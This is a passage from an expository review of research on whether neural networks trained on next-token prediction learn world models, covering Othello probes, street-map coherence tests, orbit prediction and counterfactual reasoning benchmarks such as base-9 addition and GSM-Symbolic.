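As a network processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers, which is the network's internal activity at that point. To find out whether the activity contains some property, such as who owns a square on the board, researchers record it for many inputs where they know the right answer. They train a probe on most of these examples and test it on the rest. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

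score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *wₙxₙ*

The *x* values are the activity and the *w* values are the probe's weights. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network that can detect more complicated patterns.

A probe can succeed even if the network has no world model. A nonlinear probe might compute the property itself from input information that the network merely passes along. The property might also be easy to read from the raw input or the output. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) call a world model "learned" only if an equally simple probe cannot read it from the input, and "emergent" only if such a probe cannot read it from the output. Even a world model that passes both tests may not affect the network's output.

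Comparing the trained network with an untrained one helps to show how much of the probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers need to intervene by changing the network's activity and checking whether the output changes as it should. OpenAI did this with the unit that tracked whether Amazon reviews were positive or negative, one of Sutskever's examples. When the researchers fixed the unit at one value, the network wrote positive reviews, and at another value it wrote negative ones. The unit therefore affected the tone of the text, though it could not determine each next character.

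### A network trained on Othello moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so a list of moves doesn't directly show the colour of the disc on each square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each token was the name of a square, such as C4. They did not give the network the rules, a picture of the board, or any information about which squares are adjacent. After training, the move it gave the highest probability was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

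To check whether the network had memorised games, the researchers trained another one without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. On the excluded games, the new network's top choice was still illegal only 0.02% of the time. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, so some of the positions may have appeared in training, but the sequences were all new.

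The researchers then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. The best linear probe was wrong 20% of the time, not much better than the 27% on an untrained network. The best nonlinear probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time, compared with about 25% on the untrained network. Training must therefore have made the board much easier to read from the network.

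Li and colleagues changed the colour of one disc at a time by adjusting the network's activity until the probe's output matched the new colour, then let the calculation continue. In one case they describe, the next layer changed the disc back, so they repeated the edit in each later layer. They then took as many of the network's most likely moves as there were legal moves on the edited board, and counted the mistakes. Judged against the edited board, the predictions averaged 2.68 mistakes without an edit and 0.12 with one.

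The researchers also tried 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce. On these, the edits reduced the average number of mistakes from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have learned from its training games which moves to expect on those boards, so it must have been using the edited squares to determine which moves were legal. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone can give.

### Mine and yours

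Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was nonlinear "in an essential way". Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the probes had been trained on the wrong labels. The network represents a disc as "mine" or "yours", meaning that it belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. These labels make sense for predicting legal moves because the same rule then works for both players.

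A simplified example shows why a linear probe for black and white fails. Suppose one number in the network is +1 when a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. Then +1 means black on black's turn and white on white's turn. To work out the colour, a probe would have to multiply this number by another that shows whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do because it only computes weighted sums.

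A linear probe read the board with up to 99.6% accuracy using the new labels, compared with about 75% using black and white. A probe's failure therefore doesn't show that information is missing, because the network may represent it in terms the researchers haven't considered.

The linear code also made editing simpler. Where Li and colleagues had searched for a change over many small steps, Nanda and colleagues added a single list of numbers to the activity in each layer:

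new activity = old activity + *α* × direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty"

Here *α* controls the size of the change. This method reduced the average number of mistakes from 2.72 to 0.10 when changing a disc's owner, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when removing a disc.

Other researchers have reproduced the main results. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, rebuilt the linear probes and achieved nearly perfect edits. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, and concluded that all seven had learned the board's layout. The models' internal features were also very similar, which suggests the result doesn't depend on one network.

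### A board computed by many local rules

These results don't show how the network works out the board from the moves. In 2024, researchers who tried to trace this calculation found many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. For example, if someone had played A4 and squares B4 and C4 were occupied, the network treated this as evidence that B4, C4 and D4 belonged to the opponent. This rule was sometimes wrong, and other rules corrected its errors in later layers.

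The researchers found something similar in how the network picked legal moves. Othello has 1,036 disc patterns that can make a move legal, and in just three of the network's layers they found units that detected about three quarters of these patterns almost perfectly. Other units responded to how far the game had progressed, which helps because nobody can play in a corner during the first few moves. The researchers called the network's method a "bag of heuristics", though they couldn't rule out that it had also learned a single compact procedure.

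Nanda and colleagues had already found that the network sometimes computed the legal moves before it had finished computing the board. This began about halfway through the game and became more common towards the end, when most empty squares are legal moves and a simpler rule might be enough to predict them. Editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed the predictions correctly in these late positions, so the network seems to use more than one method at once.

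Whether this counts as a world model depends partly on how we think a network should track a board. A person would update the board after each move. A transformer can't easily do this, because information from one move can reach only later layers of the calculation for the next, so each update would need at least one more layer. A game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers, so combining many local clues at once may be close to the best it can do. Computer chips similarly add numbers using many small logical operations, none of which looks like addition.

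But the operations in a chip follow a design that gives the right answer for every pair of numbers it can hold, and the rules the network learned for Othello have no such guarantee. The network still meets most of the definition of a world model, because it represents the board, uses that representation, and nearly always updates it correctly. Its learned rules differ from the actual rules of Othello, which fit in a few sentences and have no exceptions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) similarly suggest that a network can combine a world model with heuristics, so that the world model explains only part of its behaviour.

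These results count against the idea that a network trained on sequences can learn only surface statistics, because the local rules produce a representation of something that never appears in the input. But they also weaken premise 4 of the argument from hard cases, because the network reached a very low error rate and, as far as anyone has found, did not learn a general procedure.

### Chess players and computer programs

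In the random Othello games, every legal move was equally likely, so learning about the players could not help the network predict moves. It can help with human games, because beginners and experts often make different moves in the same position. Adam Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, found that a network trained to predict records of human chess games represented the board and also estimated the players' skill. Skill is a fact about the people behind the text, so this is a small example of what Sutskever meant by learning about the reality that produced the text.

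Some chess networks also look ahead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, found that Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest chess program based on a neural network, represented good future moves. In some positions, its choice of move depended on these representations. The result shows that a transformer can learn to look ahead. But Leela receives the board as its input and was trained to play well, so the result doesn't show that a transformer would learn this by predicting records of games.

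Computer programs are closer to ordinary text. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2024), Charles Jin and Martin Rinard trained a network on short programs that move a robot around a grid. Probes could read the state of the grid partway through a program, although the text never described those states. This resembles Bender and Koller's test of a model that reads code without seeing it run, except that each program came with examples of the grid before and after. Rofin and colleagues cite both the chess and the program results as cases in which transformers learned the structure of the process that generated their training data.

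### Maps and dates in language models

For large language models, the best-known evidence comes from Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They gave Llama 2 models tens of thousands of names of places, people and works, and trained linear probes to read each one's location or date from the models' activity. These models had only been pretrained, so post-training can't explain the results.

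The table shows results for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. An R² of 1 means the probe was always right, and 0 means it did no better than guessing the average every time. The last two columns show how often the probe placed other names closer to the right answer than the name being tested, which would happen half the time by chance. For the final column, the researchers left a whole country, state, borough, century, decade or year out of the probe's training data.

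| Names | R² | Placement error | Placement error for groups left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places around the world | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Places in the United States | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Places in New York City | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Historical figures, by year of death | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| News headlines | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

The final column matters because a model might store only which country each place is in. The probe could then learn where each country is and put every place at its country's centre, so the map would come from the probe rather than the model. When Gurnee and Tegmark left a country out of the probe's training data, the probe usually put it in the right direction from other countries but in the wrong position. They call this weak evidence that the model represents where places are. The evidence for dates is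 stronger, because leaving out a whole century or decade made little difference.

They also found individual units that tracked dates or locations. In the smallest Llama 2 model, changing the value of one date unit could change the decade the model predicted when completing sentences saying that a song, film or book "was written in 19". The model was therefore using at least some of the information about dates. But a map of places doesn't represent how anything changes, and the researchers only conjecture that the maps and timelines are part of a fuller world model.

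*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) describes these representations in more detail, using much of the same data and a probe that can find curves as well as straight lines. In the smallest Llama 2 model, the probe finds a curve that follows the release dates of songs, books and films, and a similar structure for places in the United States.

### Where the maps come from

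A map inside a language model seems to show that the model has learned geography. But Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found similar maps in much simpler systems called word embeddings, which learn only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. For words *i* and *j*, the important quantity is roughly:

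log [*P*(*i*, *j*) / (*P*(*i*) × *P*(*j*))]

Karkada and colleagues studied the ratio between how often two words appear together and how often they would do so by chance. They found that for the months of the year, this ratio depends mostly on how far apart the months are, so it is about the same for April and May as for September and October. They proved that an embedding trained on such a pattern arranges the months in a circle. Years form an open curve for the same reason, and American states form a rough map. The predicted shapes closely matched those in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models.

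The months still formed a circle even when the researchers removed all information about which months appeared together, because other words also depend on the season. For example, "ski" appears more often with December than with August. A handful of such words was enough to put the months in order.

This makes the maps weaker evidence for a sophisticated world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg had already cautioned that Gurnee and Tegmark's maps might not be learned in their sense, because counts of which words occur together already contain a rough map. A model can learn geography from such counts without being able to reason about it. But real seasons and distances produce the patterns in the statistics, so a model that learns these surface statistics also learns something true about the world.

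Large language models can also use context to refine these shapes, which word embeddings can't. The word "may" is ambiguous, for example, but when the context makes clear that it means the month, the circle of months becomes more regular as the model's calculation proceeds. Karkada and colleagues also cite recent evidence that models use such shapes in their calculations. In a 2025 example, a language model used one of these curves to determine when to start a new line of text. That is better evidence of a working representation than a map alone, though tracking line length is much simpler than modelling the events in a story.

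### Why a game is an easier case than text

Learning the board in Othello greatly reduces prediction error. Suppose 30 squares are empty and 10 of them are legal moves. A network that tracks only which squares are empty has a loss of at least log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. One that computes the legal moves can reduce this to log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Learning the board therefore reduces the loss by about 1.6 bits on that move, and similar reductions are possible throughout the game. In random games, a network that can compute the legal moves has little else to learn.

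Tracking a situation helps prediction much less often in ordinary text than in Othello. A story might say that Maria left her key in a blue box and mention the key again only 20 pages later, or never. The model can reduce its error on nearly every sentence by learning more about vocabulary, names, style and common phrases. The Othello result therefore doesn't establish that a language model will track every situation it reads about.

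Li and colleagues' own results may reflect this difference. They trained a second network on championship games, in which people were trying to win. The network's top predicted move was illegal about 5% of the time, and the best probe misclassified about 9% of squares, compared with 1.7% for the network trained on random games. The second network had human strategy to learn as well as the rules, but it also had only about 112,000 training games instead of 20 million, which could by itself explain the worse results.

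The training data for a game can also be more informative than text. In *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025) trained transformers on action sequences from five planning problems that included impossible actions, labelled as such. They could extract explicit rules from the trained networks for what each action required and changed, and an ordinary planning program could use those rules. But transformers with standard attention didn't generalize to longer sequences, even when rules extracted from a transformer trained on short sequences did. Text seldom labels what is impossible, so a language model has to infer it mostly from what people leave out.

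There is some evidence that language models track situations in text. Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas (2021) gave language models English descriptions of a series of actions in a simple setting and found signs of the resulting state in the models' activity. Their probes did much better than chance but were far from perfect. They had trained the models further on that setting, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that there was no evidence that the same representation was used elsewhere. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call this a local world model, and speculate that local models may be the most we can hope to find in a general-purpose system.

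## Whether learned world models are coherent and carry over to new tasks

The transformers trained on Othello games represent the board and use that representation to predict legal moves. A full world model should also represent a situation the same way however it came about, and a network should be able to use the model for tasks it wasn't trained on. Researchers have tested this with city streets and planetary orbits, where they know exactly what a correct model would contain.

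### A street map learned from taxi routes

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to give directions in Manhattan. Each training sequence listed a starting point, a destination and the moves between them, such as "north" or "southeast". The transformers never saw a map of the 4,580 intersections, so they could learn the streets only by predicting moves. One training set contained the shortest routes for real taxi trips, another allowed for simulated traffic, and a third consisted of 91 million random walks.

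All three networks did well on the usual tests. Their most probable next move was legal almost 100% of the time. Given a starting point and destination that had not been paired in training, they produced a possible route 96% to 99% of the time. Linear probes identified the current intersection from the networks' activity with at least 91% accuracy.

But legal moves can be weak evidence of a correct map. Imagine a version of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, an example from Vafa and colleagues. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that always gives every column the same probability suggests a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it keeps no record of the board. Vafa and colleagues also prove that if a model always gives some probability to every legal move and none to any illegal one, it is correct in the sense that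 it allows exactly the sequences the true world allows. The Connect Four example shows that nearly perfect prediction doesn't guarantee this.

### Two measures of coherence

The researchers' two measures, compression and distinction, compare the continuations a network allows after different sequences. Suppose a town has two parallel streets running east, each with four corners, and a cross street at every corner. From the south-west corner, "east, north" and "north, east" both lead to the second corner of the northern street, so a network with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. Compression measures how often the network allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same place.

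Distinction measures whether a network distinguishes places that differ. After "east" the traveller is at the second corner of the southern street, and after "east, east" at the third. The legal moves from both corners are east, west and north, so looking one move ahead can't show whether the network distinguishes them. But the traveller can go east twice more only from the second corner. Recall is the share of such continuations, possible from one place but not the other, that the network allows only from the correct place. Precision is the share of the differences in the network's predictions that match real differences between the places.

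In the main test, a network counted as allowing a continuation if it gave each of the continuation's moves a probability above 1%. To test compression, the researchers sampled 30 continuations after one history and checked whether the network also allowed them after the other. A single disagreement counted as a failure. The table's last column shows how often the networks reached the destination by a legal route when the researchers replaced the networks' moves with random legal ones 10% of the time.

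| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% |

The low scores for shortest routes partly reflect the training data. A perfect predictor of shortest routes would miss many continuations that the map allows, because it would give almost no probability to moves that lengthen the trip. Random walks are a fairer test because they use every street. The network trained on them distinguished places almost perfectly but treated two routes to the same place alike only half the time.

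Compression is a strict measure, though. If the 30 continuations had 50 moves each, a network whose predictions were inconsistent on one move in 2,000, at random, would fail about half the time. The score also depends on the threshold. Lowering it from 1% to 0.01% raised the random-walk network's compression to 0.79, with recall still at 0.97. At 0.0001%, compression reached 0.99 but recall fell to 0.11. The network's map was never fully correct, but it was probably better than a score of 0.50 suggests.

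Vafa and colleagues also applied the three measures to Li and colleagues' two Othello networks. The network trained on random games scored at least 0.98 on all three, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression. Ordinary next-token training can therefore produce a coherent model, at least for a board game with millions of varied examples.

### Impossible streets and detours

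The researchers used 6,400 of the random-walk network's routes to draw the map it implied. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added a road only when a route required it. The map still included streets that ran in impossible directions and roads that would have to pass over other streets, and nearly 2,000 of the routes didn't fit on it. When the researchers put random mistakes into correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional slips by a system with a correct map can't fully explain the network's errors.

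This matters in practice when a trip includes a detour. When the researchers changed 1% of moves, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 69%. Its training routes averaged about 38 moves, so roughly a third of trips would include a detour. About the same share failed, so a single detour was apparently enough to ruin most trips that had one. The random-walk network did much better, still completing 74% of its routes when the researchers changed three quarters of the moves.

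Large language models were inconsistent in a similar way on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the whole arrangement. But when two different clue lists left the same arrangements possible, it accepted some further statement after one list and rejected it after the other in 79% of cases. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the error rates don't describe current systems.

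### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

Johannes Kepler found geometric rules that predict where planets will be. One is that each orbit is an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained these rules with laws of motion and gravity that also apply to many other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits had also learned Newton's laws.

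They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it, which means they trained it further on new data, to output the force on a planet. With *m*₁ and *m*₂ for the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* for the distance between them and *G* for a constant, Newton's law gives the strength of this force:

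F = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

After training on the true forces at 1% of the points in our solar system, the network predicted the remaining forces poorly. The researchers then fine-tuned it on thousands of other systems and used a program to search for a formula that described its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none resembled Newton's. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The program did recover Newton's law every time from the predictions of a simple method that compared the true masses, positions and velocities with those in the training examples.

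### The inductive-bias probe

Force is only one quantity a network might need to work out, so Vafa and colleagues also designed a more general test based on inductive bias, which is how a network tends to generalise when the examples fit more than one pattern. A network with a world model should tend to generalise according to the state of that world.

Suppose a network has learned to predict moves along a line of five positions. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network on 100 sequences of moves, each paired with the label of the position where it ends. They then check how the network labels new sequences, and repeat the whole procedure with 100 different sets of examples. If the network generalises by position, it should give the same label to any two sequences that end in the same place and, across the repetitions, often give different labels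 to sequences that end in different places.

On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer scored 0.48 for treating identical positions alike and 0.68 for telling different ones apart. On Othello it scored 0.70 and 0.62 on the same measures, no better than an untrained transformer, although 99.9% of its top predicted moves were legal. It was worse at telling two boards apart when they allowed the same next moves. This suggests that learning to predict legal moves made those moves easier for the network to use than the board itself.

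For orbits, the labels were numbers calculated from the masses, positions and velocities. The network often made similar predictions for systems in very different states, and different predictions for systems in similar states.

The researchers also tested three large language models trained to reason, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at 10 of them, but the prompt called these numbers "outcomes" and didn't mention force. Most of the models' predictions for the other points were poor. The masses within one solar system don't change, so the force is a constant divided by the squared distance, and one example is enough to find the constant. Newton's law is common in text, so the models probably failed either to recognise that it applied or to carry out hundreds of calculations correctly. The experiment covered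 only five solar systems, and all three models are more than a year old.

### What the failures can show

It is debatable whether predicting these orbits should have taught the network about forces. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, and without that pull, Kepler's rules predict orbits as well as Newton's laws do. A light planet's path also hardly depends on its own mass, so the network had almost no way to learn the planets' masses. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reserves the term "world model" for explanations of why things happen, such as Newton's. Under a looser definition, a network that had learned Kepler's rules would have a correct and compact model of orbits.

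To make the task fairer, Vafa and colleagues trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose paths depend on both masses, and gave it two true values from each system it had to predict. The implied law of force was still wrong, this time proportional to *m*₁/*e*ʳ, which makes missing information about mass a less likely explanation for the failure.

The networks were also small and trained only on coordinates. Newton's law helps to predict text about rockets, bridges and tides as well as planets, so learning it would help a language model with a wider range of predictions. We can't assume that a large model trained on varied text would fail in the same way.

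Fine-tuning is an imperfect test too, because a network may fit the new examples without using what it already represents. Interventions have shown that Othello networks use a representation of the board to predict moves, even though they do badly on the inductive-bias probe. They can also use what they have learned for other tasks. A transformer trained to judge which colour had more discs on the board was right 95.6% of the time if it had first learned to predict moves, and 75.4% of the time if it hadn't. A low score on the probe therefore shows that a network doesn't readily generalise by state from a few examples, but the network may still have information about the state.

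People's mental maps aren't coherent either. San Diego is east of Reno, Nevada, but many people think it is west because California is west of Nevada. Neither the taxi study nor the orbit study compared networks with people, so we don't know how much coherence to demand. But people with distorted maps can usually cope with a detour, partly because they can look at the streets around them. Two of the three taxi networks failed almost completely when detours were frequent.

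### Training networks to predict more than the next token

If training with a different objective produced a more coherent world model at the same next-token error, then reaching that error would not by itself force a network to be coherent. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) partly test this in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. During training, they add a small network to predict the transformer's next internal state from its current state and the next token. They prove that if training succeeds perfectly at both this and next-token prediction, each internal state becomes a belief state, which contains everything from the past that helps predict the future. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because a transformer can look back at earlier tokens whenever it needs them.

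They compared several objectives on the Manhattan random walks. The detours in this table replaced 75% of the networks' moves.

| Training objective | Legal next moves | Compression | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 100% | 0.65 | 85% |
| Several future tokens | 100% | 0.64 | 95% |
| Next token and next internal state | 100% | 0.71 | 95% |

The ordinary network did better than the one in the original taxi study, which scored 0.50 on compression and completed 74% of routes with as many detours. Teoh and colleagues made six passes through the training data instead of one, because they found that performance was still improving after the first. Some of the original network's incoherence may therefore have come from too little training.

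Training a network to predict its next internal state made it more coherent, but the table doesn't show that its next-token error stayed the same. Two networks can both always rank legal moves highest and still have different losses, because the loss depends on the exact probabilities. In a test on children's stories, the two objectives led to about the same next-token loss, but the network trained to predict its internal states held more information about words up to 20 tokens ahead. Networks with about equal loss can therefore have different internal representations, though this test didn't measure coherence. In language models with 1.3 billion parameters, adding the internal-state objective raised perplexity slightly, from 10.52 to 10.83, while average benchmark accuracy stayed at about 58.8%.

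Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, examine why predicting several tokens at once might help. If two histories lead to the same later token, training on that token tends to make the model's internal states for those histories more similar. But it can also create false connections. In an example with only two paths, A to C to E and B to D to E, training on two steps at once strengthened a link from A to D that never appeared in the data.

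To reduce such errors, Zhong and colleagues also trained the predicted states to match the neural network's actual later states. On artificial street networks, this raised the average similarity between internal states for routes with the same goal and next position to 0.38, from 0.22 with ordinary training. Unrelated states became only slightly more similar. The method also made neural networks more robust on the Manhattan routes.

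The training data can matter as much as the objective. The planning experiments by Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner had the advantage of training data in which impossible actions were labelled. The rules extracted from those networks carried over to a new task, although a separate planning program performed the task rather than the network itself.

### The same paths with the middle steps hidden

In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (September 2026), Detkov and Thomson make a more direct comparison. They built artificial worlds of 1,024 states connected by actions. In one world, "left" always undoes "right", so if "right" leads from state 5 to state 80, "left" must lead from 80 to 5. They removed 5% of the transitions from the training data, choosing only ones that a network could infer from the rest.

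They then trained networks on the same two-step paths in two ways. In ordinary next-state training, the input included the state between the two actions. In compositional training, they hid that state, so the network had to predict where the two actions together led from the starting point.

Networks trained in the ordinary way learned every transition in the training data but did no better than chance on the missing ones. Making the networks larger or training them for longer didn't help. Many of their wrong answers gave the result of a different action from the same state. With compositional training, networks got an average of 96% of the missing transitions right in worlds with any of these rules:

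- one action undoes another;
- two actions have the same result in either order;
- one action has the same result as two others in sequence.

Both methods train the network to predict the state after the first action, and the resulting networks predicted the observed transitions perfectly. This is the clearest evidence that accurate prediction doesn't force a network to learn the rules of its world. But the missing transitions added nothing to the training loss, so the experiment doesn't show that a network would keep making errors that training penalised.

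Detkov and Thomson also fine-tuned language models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters to predict the next token in text about family relationships. The training text differed only in wording. Some models read sentences like "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", while others read "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". The researchers then tested the models on grandparent relationships missing from that text. Models trained on the first wording were right about 1% of the time, compared with 73% for the second. The second wording makes the test easier because it nearly states the answer, but the first contains the same information, and the models hardly used it.

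Ordinary writing sometimes gives every step and sometimes leaves steps for the reader to work out, as a detective story does before the culprit is named. These results suggest that next-token prediction can teach a model to combine facts when the text skips the steps between them, but does little to teach this when the text states every step.

Even with hidden steps, the networks' inferences were limited. None learned a rule that repeating an action several times leads back to the start, as four quarter turns do. In worlds where the order of two actions doesn't matter, networks trained on two-step paths got right 95% of the transitions that followed directly from the training data. Accuracy fell to 49% for transitions that required inferring another missing transition first, and to 15% for those that required one more inference. Training on four-step paths raised the 49% to 95%, but accuracy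 remained much lower for transitions that required more inferences.

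## Reasoning tests: altered problems, new problems and internal mechanisms

Detkov and Thomson built their own artificial worlds, so they knew which transitions their networks had seen and which the networks had to infer. Researchers studying large language models rarely know what the training text contained, so a correct answer may come from memory. To test for reasoning, they alter a familiar problem so that the remembered answer is wrong, set a new problem whose answer nobody has published, or trace the calculation inside the model as it answers.

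A model can't have recalled the right answer to an altered or new problem, but it may still have used a heuristic or a remembered method. Tracing the model's internal mechanisms usually covers only one question at a time.

### Addition in base 9

In ordinary base 10, "27" means two tens and seven ones, but in base 9 it means two nines and seven ones. To add 27 and 35 in base 9, we add 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine and three ones, so we write 3 and carry 1. The answer is 63, whereas in base 10 it is 62. Someone who understands carrying only has to carry at nine instead of ten.

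Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave four language models 1,000 two-digit addition problems in each of several bases. GPT-4 got every sum right in base 10 but only 23.4% in base 9. When prompted to work step by step, it got 98.2% right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. It could give the next number in base 9 correctly 90% of the time, so its errors weren't simply due to a failure to process the instruction to use base 9.

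They altered ten other tasks in the same spirit. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on five of the eleven, with step-by-step prompting.

| Task | What changed | Familiar version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98% | 39% |
| Working out what a program outputs | Lists start at position 1 instead of 0 | 74% | 25% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | 88% | 54% |
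| Deciding whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 99% | 83% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | The rule for one attribute is inverted | 100% | 61% |

GPT-4 had almost no ability to judge the altered chess openings, since its accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. It did better than chance on most of the other tasks.

GPT-4's accuracy at addition seems to have depended on how common each number base is in text. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, and without step-by-step prompting GPT-4 got 82% of sums right in base 8 and 63% in base 16. It got 23% right in base 9 and 38% in base 11, although these are closer to base 10. A general procedure for addition would not produce this pattern.

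But with 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 39% to 88%, so it could carry out most of the procedure after seeing it done. Models that did better on a familiar task also tended to do better on the altered one, so part of the skill carried over. Wu and colleagues conclude that the same model can both reason and recite.

The altered tasks may also be harder in themselves. Sums in base 9, for example, have slightly more digits on average. People would probably be slower at the altered tasks too. Wu and colleagues argue that people would succeed given enough time, but they didn't test any people. The models they tested came out in 2023 or earlier, so the scores are out of date.

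### Likely and unlikely answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) chose their altered problems based on what next-token prediction rewards. They reasoned that a model trained to predict text should be more accurate when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant.

One of their tasks was to decode a cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is a common way to hide spoilers and jokes online, and appears over 100 times more often in internet text than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. Given the same sentence encoded with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

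The likelihood of the answer also mattered. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the hidden text was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was unlikely. It reversed lists of words correctly 97% of the time if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it wasn't. It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but made a mistake when it had to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

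GPT-4 may have been partly decoding the text even when it made these mistakes. Suppose its partial decoding favours the right sentence over a more ordinary one by 1,000 to 1, but the ordinary sentence is 10,000 times more common in text. A good predictor would combine the two and favour the ordinary sentence by 10 to 1. The wrong answer about the apocalypse has the same first letter as the right one and almost the same length, so it looks like the result of decoding that was too uncertain to outweigh what people usually write.

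The difference between shifts is a bigger problem for the argument from prediction error. A single procedure that works for any shift would be useful more often than a separate routine for 13, so under the quantization model we would expect it to be learned first. But GPT-4 apparently had a routine that worked well for 13 and something much less reliable for 12. Rare shifts add so little to the loss that training put little pressure on GPT-4 to correct this.

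McCoy and colleagues considered only next-word prediction and left the effects of post-training for later work. In a 2024 follow-up, they found that OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, was much better than earlier models at the rare versions of many tasks. But it was still more accurate when the right answer was a likely string of words.

### Reworded school mathematics

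GSM8K, a popular test of school mathematics, has been public since 2021, so models may have trained on its questions and solutions. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of the questions into templates and filled each with 50 combinations of new names and numbers. It also introduced harder versions. For example, one question asks what a 60-minute phone call costs if the price per minute drops after ten minutes, and the harder version adds a second drop after 25 minutes and a discount on bills over $10.

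In a third version, they added a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
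|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 81% | 38% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79% | 42% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 95% | 88% | 63% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 93% | 94% | 77% |

New names and numbers made only a small difference to most models, and researchers dispute whether the difference is real. A score of 87% on 100 questions has a standard error of more than 3 percentage points, so chance could account for many of the drops. Ivanova and colleagues reanalysed the results on this basis and argued that several were not statistically significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this follows from their critics' assumptions but reject those assumptions. They argue that a solver who understands a question should get it right whatever the people in it are called, so each question should be compared with its own reworded copies. Gemma 2 9B sometimes failed reworded copies of questions it had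 answered correctly.

The extra conditions and irrelevant remarks caused much larger drops in accuracy. Arithmetic mistakes don't explain these drops, because Gemma 2 9B still got about 97% of its individual calculations right on the questions with two extra conditions. Most models didn't recover the lost accuracy even when the prompt included eight worked solutions to the same question with different numbers.

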